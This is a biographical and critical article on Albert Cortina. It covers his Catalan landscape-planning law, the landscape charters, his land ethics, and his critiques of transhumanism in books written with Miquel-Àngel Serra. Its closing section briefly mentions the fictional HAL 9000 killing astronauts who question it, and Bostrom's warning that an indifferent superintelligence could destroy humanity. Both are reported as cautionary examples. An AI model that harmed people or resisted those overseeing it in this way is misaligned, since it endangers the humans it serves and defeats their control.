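# Albert Cortina: from planning law in Catalonia to the critique of transhumanism

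## His career in planning and landscape law

Albert Cortina Ramos, born in Barcelona in 1961, is a Catalan lawyer and urban planner. Since 2013 he has also written and lectured against transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan beyond their present biological limits. Readers outside planning know him for this criticism, especially for *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* (2015), a book he edited with the biologist Miquel-Àngel Serra.

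A few other terms recur in his work. The engineer Ray Kurzweil and others forecast a technological singularity, a moment when advances in artificial intelligence will change society in ways we cannot predict. Human enhancement means using science or technology on the body to improve a person's performance. Cortina uses "transhuman" for a person whom technology has partly enhanced, and "posthuman" for a being whose abilities so exceed ours that it is no longer human. He turned to these subjects after two decades of work on how a community decides which changes to a place it will accept.

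### Training, practice and teaching

Cortina trained in law and planning at the Autonomous University of Barcelona (UAB) and the Polytechnic University of Catalonia (UPC). He then took master's degrees at the UAB in regional, urban and metropolitan studies and in territorial and population studies. These details, like much of what is in print about his life, come from the author's note in his book with Serra. The note gives no years for the degrees.

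Cortina directs DTUM, a practice that opened in 1992 and has its office in Sant Cugat del Vallès, outside Barcelona. *Presentación del libro ¿Humanos o posthumanos? de Albert Cortina* (2015), a notice from the La Palma biosphere reserve in the Canary Islands, lists the firm's fields as administrative law, spatial planning, landscape management, urban planning and the environment. The firm's clients are governments, public bodies and private companies. Cortina had sat for years on one of the reserve's technical commissions, and in 2015 the reserve made him a goodwill ambassador. In *No sabemos qué es el bien común*, written for the newspaper *Expansión*, Zanón (2017) reported that Cortina also worked on the territorial plan for metropolitan Barcelona and on the preservation of Torre Negra, a natural area in Sant Cugat.

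From 1999 to 2006 he co-directed the UAB's master's degree in landscape intervention and management with the geographer Jaume Busquets, his partner in most of the work described below. According to *Jaume Busquets*, a speaker's profile from Barcelona's Centre for Contemporary Culture (CCCB), Busquets later became deputy director for landscape in the Catalan government. Cortina has also served as secretary of the Catalan Society for Territorial Planning, an affiliate of the Institute for Catalan Studies. By 2017 Zanón was introducing him as a teacher and researcher in applied ethics at both the UAB and the UPC.

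According to CCCB's *Albert Cortina*, he was a legal adviser on the landscape laws of Catalonia and Galicia, and an expert for the Spanish environment ministry when Spain was putting the European Landscape Convention into effect. The only texts it lists him as co-drafting are the landscape charters of the Penedès and the Berguedà, so the charters are much better evidence of his own thinking than the laws. Short biographies often do not separate his advisory work from his drafting. Zanón, for instance, writes in another CCCB text that he worked "on" the Catalan landscape law.

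### The Convention and the landscape laws

European legal systems had long protected mainly exceptional landscapes, and had treated them as fixed. The European Landscape Convention, a treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in Florence in 2000, applies far more widely. Joan Ganyet, whose assessment of the Catalan law appears in *Resúmenes en castellano*, presented the treaty as a response to the loss of diversity in Europe's landscapes over recent decades.

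In *Landscape and territory*, Busquets Fàbregas and Cortina Ramos (2017) quote a definition of landscape as "a part of a territory as perceived by people", with a character that comes from nature, human activity or both. By this definition, the edge of a housing estate is as much a landscape as a gorge is. They stress that most people live among ordinary landscapes like this, which have no special protection and for which planners lacked a method.

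*Estudi per a l'establiment de criteris per a la intervenció*, by Busquets, Cortina and Farré, lists the duties of states that join the Convention. They must identify and evaluate their landscapes, analyse the forces changing them, and introduce instruments for landscape protection, management and planning. The treaty defines protection as conserving features that have heritage value, management as steering the changes that social and economic life brings about, and planning as restoring or creating landscapes. The authorities also set "landscape quality objectives", which describe what the inhabitants want their surroundings to be like, so the public has to take part.

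The Catalan parliament declared its adherence to the European Landscape Convention on 14 December 2000, less than two months after the Council of Europe approved the text. Catalonia's Law 8/2005, of 8 June, applied the Convention's ideas almost three years before the treaty came into force in Spain on 1 March 2008. In an interview with Baulies about the government's landscape policy, Busquets said the law had simply taken over the Convention's definition of landscape.

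The law and Decree 343/2006, which develops it, gave planners several new instruments. The Landscape Observatory of Catalonia draws up catalogues that record an area's landscapes, their values and condition, and the quality objectives for them. Landscape directives then carry those objectives into the territorial plans. The Generalitat de Catalunya, the Catalan government, prepares each catalogue in parallel with the territorial plan for the same area, so that the plan takes landscape into account. Impact and integration studies forecast how individual building projects will affect their surroundings. Besides these official instruments, the law recognises the landscape charter, an agreement that is voluntary to sign.

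### How a landscape charter is made

A landscape charter is a voluntary agreement among public bodies, owners and associations on how to protect and manage an area's landscape. Cortina, in *Les cartes del paisatge a Catalunya*, a chapter of 2009, explains how to make one, following a protocol that the Catalan government issued in 2006. One local party has to take the lead and see to the drafting. The work then goes through four steps:

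1. The drafting team makes a diagnosis. It finds out what is changing the landscape, what people value in it, what threatens those values and which legal protections already apply.
2. The team presents the diagnosis to everyone with a stake in the area, and together they settle quality objectives and strategies. Surveys, citizens' juries, consultative committees and consensus conferences are all possible tools. The objectives have to agree with the official catalogue and directives, but go into more detail.
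3. The parties draw up a management programme that says who will do what, with which instruments and money, and by when.
4. They sign a consensus document.

Cortina focuses mostly on the negotiation over objectives, which he treats as a form of mediation. Public authorities give up their position above the other parties and become one negotiator among several. He quotes Núria Font's definition of mediation, which requires a neutral mediator, but then allows a member of the drafting team to mediate if all the parties agree. This is a weakness because the mediator may already have helped write the diagnosis, which Cortina wants to be a short argument rather than a neutral inventory. It should show where the landscape is heading and prepare the way for consensus. The mediator may therefore have framed the problem before the negotiation begins. The parties can protect themselves by refusing a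 mediator, but only if they notice the framing.

The Alt Penedès, the central county of the Penedès wine region, was the first of his two cases. The region has 27,692 hectares of vines, not much less than Champagne, and most of them are in the county. In 2002 Terra Vitium, an association of wine and cava employers and farm unions, agreed with three departments of the Catalan government that the county should have a charter. Cortina directed the preparatory study with Busquets and the biologist Carme Farré. *Estudi del paisatge vitivinícola de l'Alt Penedès* (Busquets i Fàbregas, Canela i Farré and colleagues, 2004) summarised it in May 2004.

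The team studied statistics on the wine sector and urban growth, reviewed the land's legal status, did fieldwork, interpreted photographs and interviewed well-informed local people. Busquets and colleagues found two sources of pressure. The first was the growers, who had abandoned steep vineyards, merged plots, flattened slopes with heavy earthworks and replaced traditional bush vines with trellises. The second was closeness to Barcelona, which had brought terraced and detached housing, industrial and logistics estates, roads and uncontrolled billboards.

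They called an impact "destabilising" only where it undermined the values of the landscape, as when earthworks caused erosion or dry-stone walls and farmhouses disappeared. Those values included biodiversity, heritage, local identity and economic value, since an attractive vineyard can raise the price of its wine. They did not treat change itself as damage. Vineyards had changed repeatedly over two centuries, and no scheme would last unless growers could make a living from it.

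On 9 December 2004 the president of the county council, all 27 mayors, government officials, unions and business associations signed the charter. They agreed to protect the landscape through active management, to write landscape criteria into plans of every kind, and to adopt a code of good practice for vineyards. They also agreed to create a participatory body and a technical office, and left the office to define the quality objectives and draft the management programme. They therefore signed before doing much of the work that the 2006 protocol requires before signing. The charter preceded the landscape law by six months and is best understood as a trial run for the instrument.

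By 2009 Cortina reported landscaping works on eight industrial estates and agreements with eight town councils to improve roundabouts and the entrances to towns. Growers had a set of good-practice sheets, and a model landscape ordinance was forthcoming. This is more than many voluntary agreements achieve, but it is mostly work on the edges of existing development. Cortina gave no measure of whether erosion or sprawl, the threats identified in the original study, had slowed.

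The Berguedà charter grew out of a plan to promote the county to tourists, and Cortina coordinated the drafting with Josep Gordi of the University of Girona. The mayors of all 31 municipalities signed it on 26 March 2007, along with seven local bodies and the sponsoring institutions. Its programme included some very modest actions: a network of roadside viewpoints, tree-lined approaches to towns, better-looking sites for waste containers, more orderly allotments at a former mill colony, and guidance for campsites and rural guesthouses.

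Only a few Catalan charters had been signed when Cortina reviewed them, though many councils wanted one. He placed the Catalan version between the French charter, which is more political, and the Italian, which leads to more fully designed projects. He also conceded that without money a charter becomes a rhetorical document that can't change anything. He proposed adding contracts in which the parties commit funds to named projects, and a council of signatories to check that everyone keeps their commitments. Because no one can be forced to take part, he also wanted a signed charter to improve an area's chances of public grants, which would give reluctant parties a reason to sign.

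### *Gestión del paisaje*

Cortina and Busquets set out the general theory in *Gestión del paisaje* (2009), a 703-page manual with contributions from geographers, lawyers, architects and historians. Cortina wrote the chapters on the economics of landscape, the development of Spanish landscape law and civil society's role in planning, and co-wrote the one on charters with Busquets. The editors mainly argue that landscapes always change, so a policy of freezing them will fail. In their view, landscapes become poorer when they lose their values, and managers can prevent that loss while guiding the change. Cortina also argues, to mayors and businesses, that a distinctive landscape is an economic asset and that regions lose a competitive advantage when they let theirs become generic.

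Busquets Fàbregas and Cortina Ramos describe the method most fully in their later text on the Convention. A landscape manager begins with a "territorial vision", a first reading of the place that links a few key ideas in a storyline. A systematic study of relief, soils, settlement, economy and perception then confirms or corrects that reading. The next stages are proposals, which the public helps to shape, their execution under negotiated agreements, and finally publicity and monitoring. They admit that the process moves back and forth between stages. Its strength is that it produces a plan people can understand and argue about. But the professional's idea of the place comes first and local residents mostly respond to it, a tension already present in the charters.

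Camacho Castillo, reviewing the manual, judged that the Convention's principles would not be easy to put into practice. Administrations were having serious trouble securing instruments and dedicated funds, and specialists still had not agreed on what "landscape" meant or on a method that all their disciplines accepted. The manual is also an argument for certain tools by people who had helped to make them, and it covers ecology much less than society, the economy and history.

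### An ethics for land use

If a landscape deserves care because it sells wine or attracts visitors, the same argument would favour replacing it with a logistics park that earns more. Cortina sought a stronger argument in *Ethics of the landscape*, an article in the *Ramon Llull Journal of Applied Ethics*. He accepts that a landscape is a social product and changes by nature. But when someone suddenly removes the elements that give it historical and cultural continuity, and its sense of place is lost with them, he calls the result destruction, not evolution. He argues that people who intervene in landscapes therefore need moral principles as well as technical ones. He bases these moral principles on an ethics of responsibility that includes the dignity of nature, the right of future generations to landscapes of quality, and the duties of citizens whose projects alter the places where others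 live.

The argument here depends mostly on the distinction between evolution and destruction, which is hard to apply. The Penedès growers who replaced bush vines with trellises changed the look of the county gradually, and a gradual loss can be as serious as a sudden one. The Convention's definition of landscape as territory as people perceive it creates another difficulty, because people who have grown used to warehouses may see nothing wrong with them. Cortina's appeal to the dignity of nature and to people not yet born partly answers this, since neither depends on current residents' preferences. It also goes beyond what a negotiated charter can provide, because future generations cannot be among the signatories.

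*Nova cultura del territori i ètica del paisatge* (2010), a monograph in the Catalan government's repository, treats the same theme more hopefully. It describes a "new culture of territory" that was already spreading through Catalan laws, plans, schools and media and giving rise to a new landscape ethics.

Two years later, planners were more pessimistic. Cortina was one of two rapporteurs for a working group that wrote Fòrum 2012 Catalunya 21's *Veus i discursos urbans i territorials emergents* (2012) in the wake of the Spanish property crash. The group wrote that Catalonia had wasted more land under democracy than ever before, while having more laws, regulations and plans than ever. It thought it too early for a final judgement on the recent territorial plans, but saw every sign that they had failed to withstand the pressure on land. These were the group's views and not Cortina's alone,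 but one of its questions to the profession is close to his own concerns. The group asked whether advances in the law have any effect without matching advances in the culture.

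## How he came to write about transhumanism with Miquel-Àngel Serra

Cortina's work on transhumanism began with a workshop on human enhancement in June 2013 at the Cistercian monastery of Poblet in southern Catalonia, which the biologist Miquel-Àngel Serra also attended. In a March 2015 interview with the Barcelona daily La Vanguardia, Cortina said that he and Serra decided in September 2013 to bring the subject to the public through a widely read newspaper. La Vanguardia, to which Cortina already contributed, ran an article by each of them on 29 September 2013. In 2020, Cortina dated the workshop to July, but in earlier accounts he had dated it to June.

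### The workshop at Poblet

Gennaro Auletta, of the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, taught the workshop. Poblet's prior, Lluc Torcal, gave Cortina and Serra theological guidance. Torcal had a degree in physics and, according to a biographical note in Torcal and Mallarach (2012), was part of a research programme on science and theology that the Gregorian promoted.

Auletta was friendlier to enhancement than Cortina or Serra later were. A year later, in *Human enhancement y auto-trascendencia humana*, Auletta (2014) argued that enhancement research had put human beings back at the centre of science for the first time in five centuries. He wanted people to live longer in good health and suggested that they could advise the young in return. He preferred to start with regenerative medicine because he thought it less disruptive than microchips, and he insisted that people control such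 technologies themselves instead of leaving them to governments, armies or companies. But he saw no reason to keep human biology as it is. In his view, we are the only species that biology has not fixed, and our genes have changed more since culture appeared than they did before. If he taught the same thing at Poblet, Cortina and Serra heard a Catholic case for enhancement before they wrote against it, so their faith alone does not explain their opposition.

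Religion shaped how they approached the subject. In the introduction to their book, Cortina and Serra thank Torcal, the Jesuit Javier Melloni, the abbot and Benedictine community of Montserrat, and a priest in India who gave them spiritual guidance. They also thank Josep M. Mallarach, Poblet's environmental adviser, for what he taught them about landscape and for his idea of nature as a theophany, an appearance of God, and the philosopher Victoria Camps for discussing the ethical questions with them. They open the introduction by stating that human beings evolve under the laws of a cosmic order and aspire to union with the transcendent, and they admit that this may seem provocative in a secular culture.

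### The two articles

Serra had spent more than fourteen years at the European Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy, working on environmental toxicology and human health. He was dean of health sciences at the International University of Catalonia from 2002 to 2005, then became research manager of a neuropharmacology laboratory at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. He also taught bioethics.

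Cortina wrote the longer article, on the singularity. He set out Kurzweil's forecast that human intelligence will merge with technology and that the non-biological intelligence of posthumans will spread through the universe. He also quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines transhumanism as a movement that asserts a moral duty to improve human capacities and remove the unwanted parts of the human condition, even death. Cortina described most of this in the future tense and did not ask how likely it was. He was more interested in what it would do to society, especially whether a few posthumans would come to dominate everyone else, though he made no prediction about that. He wrote that the "human project" is open and that people can still set limits to technology, and he based those limits on natural law.

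Serra's article warned about transhumanism. He began with Albert Camus's remark that man is the only creature who refuses to be what he is, and he credited this dissatisfaction with our success as a species. Transhumanists, he argued, would take the dissatisfaction much further than medicine does, with chips that link minds to computers and athletes whom no ordinary runner could match. Changes to the brain might also alter how we deliberate and so reduce our freedom. In the long run, enhancement would mean that we cease to be what we now are, perhaps after a period of submission to posthumans. He pointed out that bioethical codes forbid germline modification, which makes genetic changes that descendants inherit, to prevent this.

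The ban supports only part of his case, because it covers inherited changes, while most of his examples are implants and doping, which children do not inherit. Germline editing did soon become a pressing subject. At the book's launch on 23 March 2015, Serra (2015), in *Presentació del llibre ¿Humanos o posthumanos?*, cited a call for prudence that the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and 18 other scientists had just published in *Science*. A month later, newspapers reported that researchers at Sun Yat-sen University in China had edited human embryos for the first time, to correct the gene behind a hereditary blood disease.

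Correcting one gene is still a long way from making a new species. Ramon Maria Nogués, a biologist and priest whom the Catalan magazine Valors interviewed for *Transhumanisme* (2015), flatly denied that a new species was on its way. He said that improving human beings substantially would mean acting on an extraordinarily complex biological pattern as a whole, and that some technical interventions would be more likely to wreck it. Like Serra, he wanted caution, but his reason was that technology can injure people. That is a better reason than Serra's, because it holds even if posthumans never arrive.

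### The smart city

Cortina drew on his profession in one passage of his article. He presented the smart city, which uses sensors and networks to manage its services, as an enhancement of the human habitat, parallel to the enhancement of the body. Planners would treat the city as an information system, separate the information from the physical streets and buildings, and feed it into an external operating system. Cortina asked whether such networks might lead to a "democratic noocracy", in which people pool their intelligence, govern themselves collectively and share power horizontally, or to "cybernetic totalitarianism".

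He explained the connection between planning and transhumanism to Esther Peñas of the magazine *Ethic* in July 2015. He said that people had until then used technology to improve their surroundings (the countryside, the cities, the economy), and that transhumanists were the first to propose improving the person instead. Cortina had spent twenty years working on those surroundings, so this was the next question for him. Carlos Batlle, an interior designer who was one of the first readers to reply, advised others to read the article after two earlier ones by Cortina, on "urbanism 3.0" and on the care of Creation. Cortina followed the same order in his slides for a talk in Santander in September 2016, which start with the human habitat and smart cities.

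He took some of his vocabulary from the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought the Earth was developing towards a "noosphere", a sphere of pure mind. Cortina told Peñas that the theory still interested him, although scientists and theologians had rejected it.

The parallel between city and body works best for the question of who decides. In a broadcast interview in March 2015, Cortina said that society as a whole, not a council of wise men, should agree on the limits to enhancement. That is close to how he had wanted landscape charters to work. But people cannot remove genes their parents chose for them the way a town can remove its sensors, and they cannot take part in the negotiation beforehand. His two outcomes for the city also leave out the most ordinary one, in which the council buys the sensors and remains accountable to voters.

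He later grew more suspicious of noocracy. In 2013 he saw a democratic noocracy as the hopeful outcome. By March 2015 he was warning that a noocracy might replace democracy, and in January 2016 he and Serra warned in El País that an undemocratic one could rule the world.

### Debate 3.0

Readers could comment under the online version of the two articles, and their first comments were short. Cortina and Serra coordinated the discussion for twelve months, and the texts grew longer. By the end they had 223 texts by 213 people, nearly all identified by name and profession. They called it Debate 3.0, although the first contributors replied to the articles, mostly Cortina's, rather than to one another.

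Cortina had written that love and altruism are the key mechanisms of human evolution. Jaume Busquets, his partner in the landscape work, replied that hatred and selfishness are also part of our natural design and our culture. Busquets thought enhancement might be one more stage in a long history of toolmaking, with the tools now applied to ourselves, and concluded that we have to protect ourselves from ourselves. This is a serious objection to Cortina's hopeful ending, because if Busquets is right, a better humanism won't be enough and someone will have to enforce the limits.

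Cortina quoted many of the other replies in his 2020 article, and they differ on basic points. Camps argued that knowing we must die makes our way of living human, so an attempt to remove that limit would end the human condition. Conxita Salavert, a pharmacist, had no objection to implants that enabled people to stand or gave people enough intelligence to run their own lives. Cortina had suggested in the broadcast interview that society might allow changes to the "chassis" but not to consciousness or intelligence, which would have ruled out the second kind of implant. Ricard Solé, a physicist and biologist, thought that a world that took education seriously would probably be posthuman already, and that the present one, where children go without schools and food, is still "prehuman".

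Even the Catholic clergy disagreed among themselves. Lucio Adrián Ruiz, a priest, held that only human beings can think, love and decide. Melloni asked whether neurons create consciousness or receive it, and whether artificial brains could receive it too if neurons do.

In her review *Nuevos delirios a la sombra de la tecnología*, the philosopher Sandra Ruiz lists architects, nurses, geologists, lawyers and artists among the contributors, who included Buddhists, Jews, Muslims, Bahá'ís and non-believers. Cortina told the Diari de Sant Cugat (2015) that he was most surprised by a text from a 22-year-old biologist who had become a shepherd and wrote about the cycle of the sheep. He also singled out José Cordeiro, a prominent transhumanist.

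The contributors were not a representative sample, however. García Cuadrado (2016), in *Reseñas*, a review for the theology journal *Scripta Theologica*, observed that they were educated people, mainly from Barcelona, and that nobody should read the result as a referendum. Busquets, Camps, Melloni and Mallarach also knew one or both of the editors. The articles that prompted the responses were not neutral either. Serra had asked readers whether they were ready for posthumans or wanted to remain human, with their "inalienable dignity". García Cuadrado found that most of the common arguments opposed posthumanism, and that inequality was the most frequent objection. The responses are evidence of which objections educated Catalans found persuasive when two critics asked them, but very weak evidence of how many people in Catalonia held them.

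### The book and its reviewers

The Barcelona publisher Fragmenta released *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* in March 2015. The two original articles take up only a few of its 525 pages, while Debate 3.0 takes up about 450. In the last part, Cortina and Serra list 250 questions under 51 keywords for the reader to answer. They gave their royalties to a Catalan foundation for people with intellectual disabilities.

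Ruiz praised the originality of moving an online discussion into print, and the work that had gone into the keywords. She also found the book repetitive in places because so many contributors repeated each other's points. García Cuadrado called it an experimental book, more useful as a guide to public opinion than as scholarship. He thought the closing questions showed that posthumanist ideas have little depth, since nobody can understand the posthuman without first defining the human. Cortina has the same problem, as he acknowledged in the broadcast interview that there was still no consensus on what a human being is.

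Xavier Vilella reviewed the book in Temes d'Avui (2017), a Catalan theology journal. He agreed with the editors that citizens should not be just spectators of such changes, and he praised the bibliography. Cortina and Serra both had articles in the same issue. All three reviewers wrote for Catholic institutions or journals, so their approval is weak evidence of how readers who did not share the book's starting point would receive it.

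*¿Humanos o posthumanos?* reached a wide public for a book of its kind. Salmerón (2021), in *La editorial Fragmenta reedita "¿Humanos o posthumanos?" y "El cerebro espiritual"*, reported more than 150 press items and over a hundred related events, some in Latin America. Fragmenta issued a third edition in March 2021.

### The Santander course and the books of 2016

On 2–4 September 2015, Cortina and Serra directed a summer course at the Menéndez Pelayo International University in Santander. It spent a day each on the singularity, human enhancement and "neuroeducation", which applies brain research to teaching. The lectures became their second book, *Humanidad infinita* (2016).

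The two men divided the work much as they had in 2013. Cortina opened the part on the singularity with a general account of transhumanism, which he had given at the course as *Transhumanismo y singularidad tecnológica* (Cortina, 2015). Serra opened the part on enhancement with a survey of genetic, pharmacological and electronic techniques, their benefits and their risks. They kept these roles in interviews. In El Mundo's *La tecnología nos hará inmortales* (2015), Serra explained implants and insisted that people who draw their knowledge from the internet must remain able to deliberate freely. Cortina said that society should judge enhancements for healthy people case by case, and that "the universal force of Love" is the true singularity.

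The new book had fewer authors than the first, but they were specialists, and they disagreed about whether the singularity would happen. Ramón López de Mántaras, who directed a public research institute on artificial intelligence in Barcelona, doubted it and thought human-like AI was still distant. Eduardo Fernández, an engineer and entrepreneur in Silicon Valley, was convinced that it would come and that "good" and "bad" AI systems would coexist. César Nombela, the university's rector, who wrote the prologue, suspected that many transhumanist proposals rested on hypotheses that would never be confirmed. In their epilogue to *Humanidad Infinita*, Cortina and Serra (2016) replied that society should debate these aspirations whether or not they are illusions. That is reasonable as a call for discussion but harder to defend as a warning of extinction, because the strength of such a warning depends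 on how likely extinction is.

In July 2015 Cortina told Peñas that he took a "techno-optimist" view within posthumanism and that humanity should not slow this stage of its evolution. Six months later, he and Serra took a sharper tone in an El País article, describing transhumanism as an ideology that provides moral cover for the technological side of neoliberalism. In a column printed beside it, Javier Sampedro made fun of the grander predictions but noted that machines already surpassed people in many fields. He thought posthumanists were more naive about politics than about science, since the most advanced AI was not in civilian hands.

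*Singulares*, the third book that Cortina and Serra edited together, also appeared in 2016. It is about the ethics of emerging technologies for people with disabilities. Disability is a difficult case for their position. In El País they had defined enhancement as boosting healthy people, as opposed to curing sick ones, but the photograph above the article showed Aimee Mullins, who lost both legs and became an athlete and model with the help of prostheses.

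## His case against transhumanism and the replies to it

Cortina set out his case most fully in the paper he gave at the Santander summer course. He spends most of it explaining what transhumanists want, often through long quotations, and gives his own view mainly at the beginning and the end. He believes that human beings have a transcendent essence and that people should improve the "human project", by which he means every side of a person and humanity as a whole.

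### The three promises

The paper sorts the transhumanist programme under superintelligence, superlongevity and superwellbeing.

The argument for superintelligence starts from speed. Electronic signals travel millions of times faster than signals between neurons, and computers keep improving while brains do not. Cortina reports Kurzweil's reasoning that AI will overtake people who stay as they are, so they should merge with it to gain its abilities. Transhumanists add that this merging has already begun, since anyone with a smartphone can look up much of what humanity knows.

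On superlongevity, he follows Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing who thinks medicine has its priorities wrong because ageing is the main source of fatal disease in the West, yet governments don't treat it as urgent. De Grey accepts that metabolism will always damage the body. He wants doctors to repair or replace the damaged parts early and repeatedly, so that damage never builds up enough to cause disease. If medicine exists to keep people alive and healthy for as long as possible, his proposal follows from that purpose.

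The philosopher David Pearce argues for superwellbeing. Natural selection shaped us to survive and pass on our genes, not to be happy. If a doctor let future parents choose their child's pain threshold and tendency to depression and anxiety, hardly anyone would choose chronic depression. Every child's genetic makeup is already a matter of chance, so Pearce thinks parents should at least improve the odds in the child's favour.

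This is a fair account of de Grey and Pearce, but Cortina attributes Kurzweil's views to too many people. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, published by the World Transhumanist Association, Bostrom (2003) notes that transhumanists disagree widely about how likely a singularity is. Cortina also writes that posthumans may replace us. Bostrom warns in the FAQ that the word "posthuman" does not imply that no humans are left, and Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, counts the machines of the future as human, though not biological. In El País, Cortina and Serra credited Pearce with the promise of abundance for everyone, but in the Santander paper that promise comes from a book by Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler.

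### A duty or a choice

Cortina's definition of transhumanism is a more serious problem. He repeats the "moral duty" wording that he had attributed to Bostrom in 2013, and credits it to Bostrom's 2005 article *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. The FAQ formally defines transhumanism as a movement that affirms "the possibility and desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition". Cortina's paper paraphrases the sentence just before this definition, then replaces the definition itself with the moral duty. Bostrom kept "possibility and desirability" in an extract he republished in 2014, and Humanity+, the association's successor, also uses the phrase.

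In the FAQ, Bostrom does argue that parents may have a narrower moral responsibility to use safe and effective genetic methods, just as they must find medical care for a sick child. But he leaves the decision to their consciences and wants the law to step in only in extreme cases, such as a change that would clearly harm the child.

If enhancement is a duty, people who refuse it are doing wrong and others may feel entitled to press them, but if it is only desirable, they can decline. According to the FAQ, that choice should be respected. Cortina was therefore arguing partly against a claim that is not in the movement's main statement. Even so, in FAPEL's *Cafè amb... Albert Cortina* (2017), he again defined transhumanism by the moral duty to enhance.

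Cortina has a better argument, which does not depend on a duty. He told Peñas that anyone unwilling to enhance would be left behind, much as a person who speaks only one language is now. If employers came to expect memory implants, a right to refuse them would offer little protection. Bostrom partly allows for this. He separates enhancements that are good in themselves, such as health, from those that merely help someone beat a competitor, such as height, and would put less emphasis on the second kind. But intelligence is both good in itself and a competitive advantage, and it is one of the enhancements transhumanists most want.

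### His objections

Cortina first objects that enhancement raises performance without developing the person. He bases this on a definition that a European Parliament workshop adopted in 2012, which mentions only individual performance. He contrasts it with a phrase from the Poblet workshop, "perfecting the human project". He also quotes Lluc Torcal, Poblet's prior, who holds that people have bodily, psychological, spiritual and social dimensions and that a real improvement must fit into all of them.

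Transhumanists can reply that the definition is not theirs. Bostrom includes emotional capacities among those to enhance, and the FAQ mentions love, serenity, the enjoyment of art and steadier commitment to a partner. The rest of the objection is mostly about method. Cortina told Peñas that people had always extended their abilities through effort and education, whereas a chip might give them several languages at once. It is a good question whether patience from a pill is worth as much as learned patience, and an atheist can ask it. Only readers who already believe in a spiritual dimension will object that enhancement leaves it out.

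Cortina also needs a way to tell good enhancements from bad ones. He does not object to technology that overcomes a disability, and he would reject whatever plainly harms humanity. Most of the dispute is about large increases in the abilities of healthy people. He told El Mundo that we should ask, with precaution and prudence, whether such an increase "perfects the human project", but that phrase itself needs explaining.

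Inequality is his strongest objection. In the Santander paper he asks who would own life-extending technology, whether only an elite would get it, and how everyone else would grow old. In El País he and Serra warned of an abyss between enhanced and unenhanced people, and of human beings reduced to sensors or products that serve private interests, the market or war. Speaking to Peñas, he cited *Elysium*, a film in which the rich live long, healthy lives while most people live in misery and work for them. The objection fits with his first complaint, because an ability that does not make someone a better person can still give them power over others.

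Bostrom concedes in the FAQ that only the wealthy may be able to afford some enhancements at first. But he argues that prices usually fall, and that vaccines and penicillin have reached millions of people in the poorest countries. He adds that rich parents already buy their children better schooling. If a society finds the gap unacceptable, he thinks it should tax the rich more and pay for enhancements through social security. He opposes a ban because it would throw away benefits that everyone could share. He also doubts that two hostile species would form, since people would have modified themselves to many different degrees.

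In *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables*, a 2025 interview, Eva Catalán asked Antonio Diéguez, a philosopher of science at the University of Málaga, about the problem of fairness. He replied that while everyone else waited for prices to fall, an elite would already have turned its economic advantage into a biological one. This seems right, because a phone works just as well for someone who buys it ten years late, but a genetic change made before birth is no use to someone who is already thirty when it becomes cheap. Public provision could still meet the objection if it began early. Cortina does not rule that out, as he told Peñas that people might steer transhumanism to reduce inequality.

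The argument against an enhanced elite needs no religious premise. The El País article ends with human dignity and the United Nations declaration of 1948. Later that month, Cortina (2016) used almost the same text in *Ètica global per un futur singular*, the summary of a talk he gave alone. He added a call to expand consciousness "from a transcendent vision", but this does not make the argument stronger.

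Cortina's objection to endless life depends on religion. He calls what transhumanists offer a "non-transcendent" immortality, and quotes the Jesuit Javier Melloni, who says that lasting is not the same as being immortal. Melloni takes from Teilhard de Chardin a distinction between growth that adds more of the same and growth that reaches a new level. A thousand more years of life would be the first kind. Cortina also cites a priest, Jaime de Cendra, who holds that people reach transcendence only through love.

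Someone who does not believe in a higher level loses nothing by missing it. Even a believer need not conclude that a longer life is wrong, since a person can seek God just as well at 150 as at 80. The FAQ says that death should be voluntary, and that people want more years to learn, to love and to see what happens. Cortina also raises secular worries about boredom, pensions and how long people would have to work. He reports the transhumanist reply that enlarged minds would not get bored, but leaves the other two worries open.

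Finally, Cortina argues that not everything we can do will be good for us. He draws on *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, which warns against seeking a separate technical fix for each problem when the problems are connected. Hardly anyone would disagree with the principle, including Bostrom. He thought there was at least a 20 per cent chance that a disaster would destroy humanity or cripple its future before it became posthuman, and he wanted to slow harmful technologies and speed up protective ones.

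The main disagreement is over where to draw the line on enhancement. Cortina appeals to natural law and a cosmic order. He sees both as dynamic and does not want to freeze human nature, just as he never wanted to freeze landscapes. In *En defensa de la dignidad posthumana*, Bostrom replies to the bioethicist Leon Kass that nature has produced too many horrors to serve as a moral guide. Cortina lists the English original in his bibliography but does not answer it. He could rely on precaution instead of natural law, and any reader might accept that, but precaution would only delay an enhancement until people knew it was safe.

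### What he said about AI

In March 2015 Cortina told La Vanguardia that AI would become part of everyday life and that nothing could stop it. He urged readers to heed the warnings about its risks, and recommended an open letter that the Boston-based Future of Life Institute had published in January. The letter set out the benefits of AI and called for work on its safety and future effects. In the Santander paper he described the letter but did not recommend it again.

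In the same answer Cortina praised Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had argued in 2000 that scientists should give up research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because it was too dangerous. The letter's signatories instead wanted AI research to continue and to become safer. Cortina's position was closer to theirs, since he did not want to halt technological change.

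The Santander paper raises the central problem in one sentence, suggesting that an AI's goals might end up differing from ours, as they do in science fiction. Cortina does not offer an answer. He had told Peñas that AI is neither good nor bad in itself and that everything depends on how people use it. That addresses misuse, but a system with the wrong goals can do harm even when its owner means well. He came closer to the problem when she mentioned HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts who question its decisions, and he said we would have to negotiate with such intelligences.

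The FAQ, which Cortina cites several times, had dealt with this twelve years earlier. Bostrom warned that a superintelligence indifferent to human welfare could cause our extinction. He wanted its builders to make friendliness to humans its highest goal, and to show before they ran it that doing so was safer than the alternatives. Bostrom was more worried and more precise about this than Cortina. In El Mundo, Miquel-Àngel Serra made the remarks about "friendly" AI, while Cortina suggested that the knowledge people store on the internet should include a global ethics.

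He wrote that perhaps no non-biological computer will ever be conscious, but "who knows?" The danger Bostrom described does not depend on whether machines are conscious, because a machine can pursue a goal without feeling anything.

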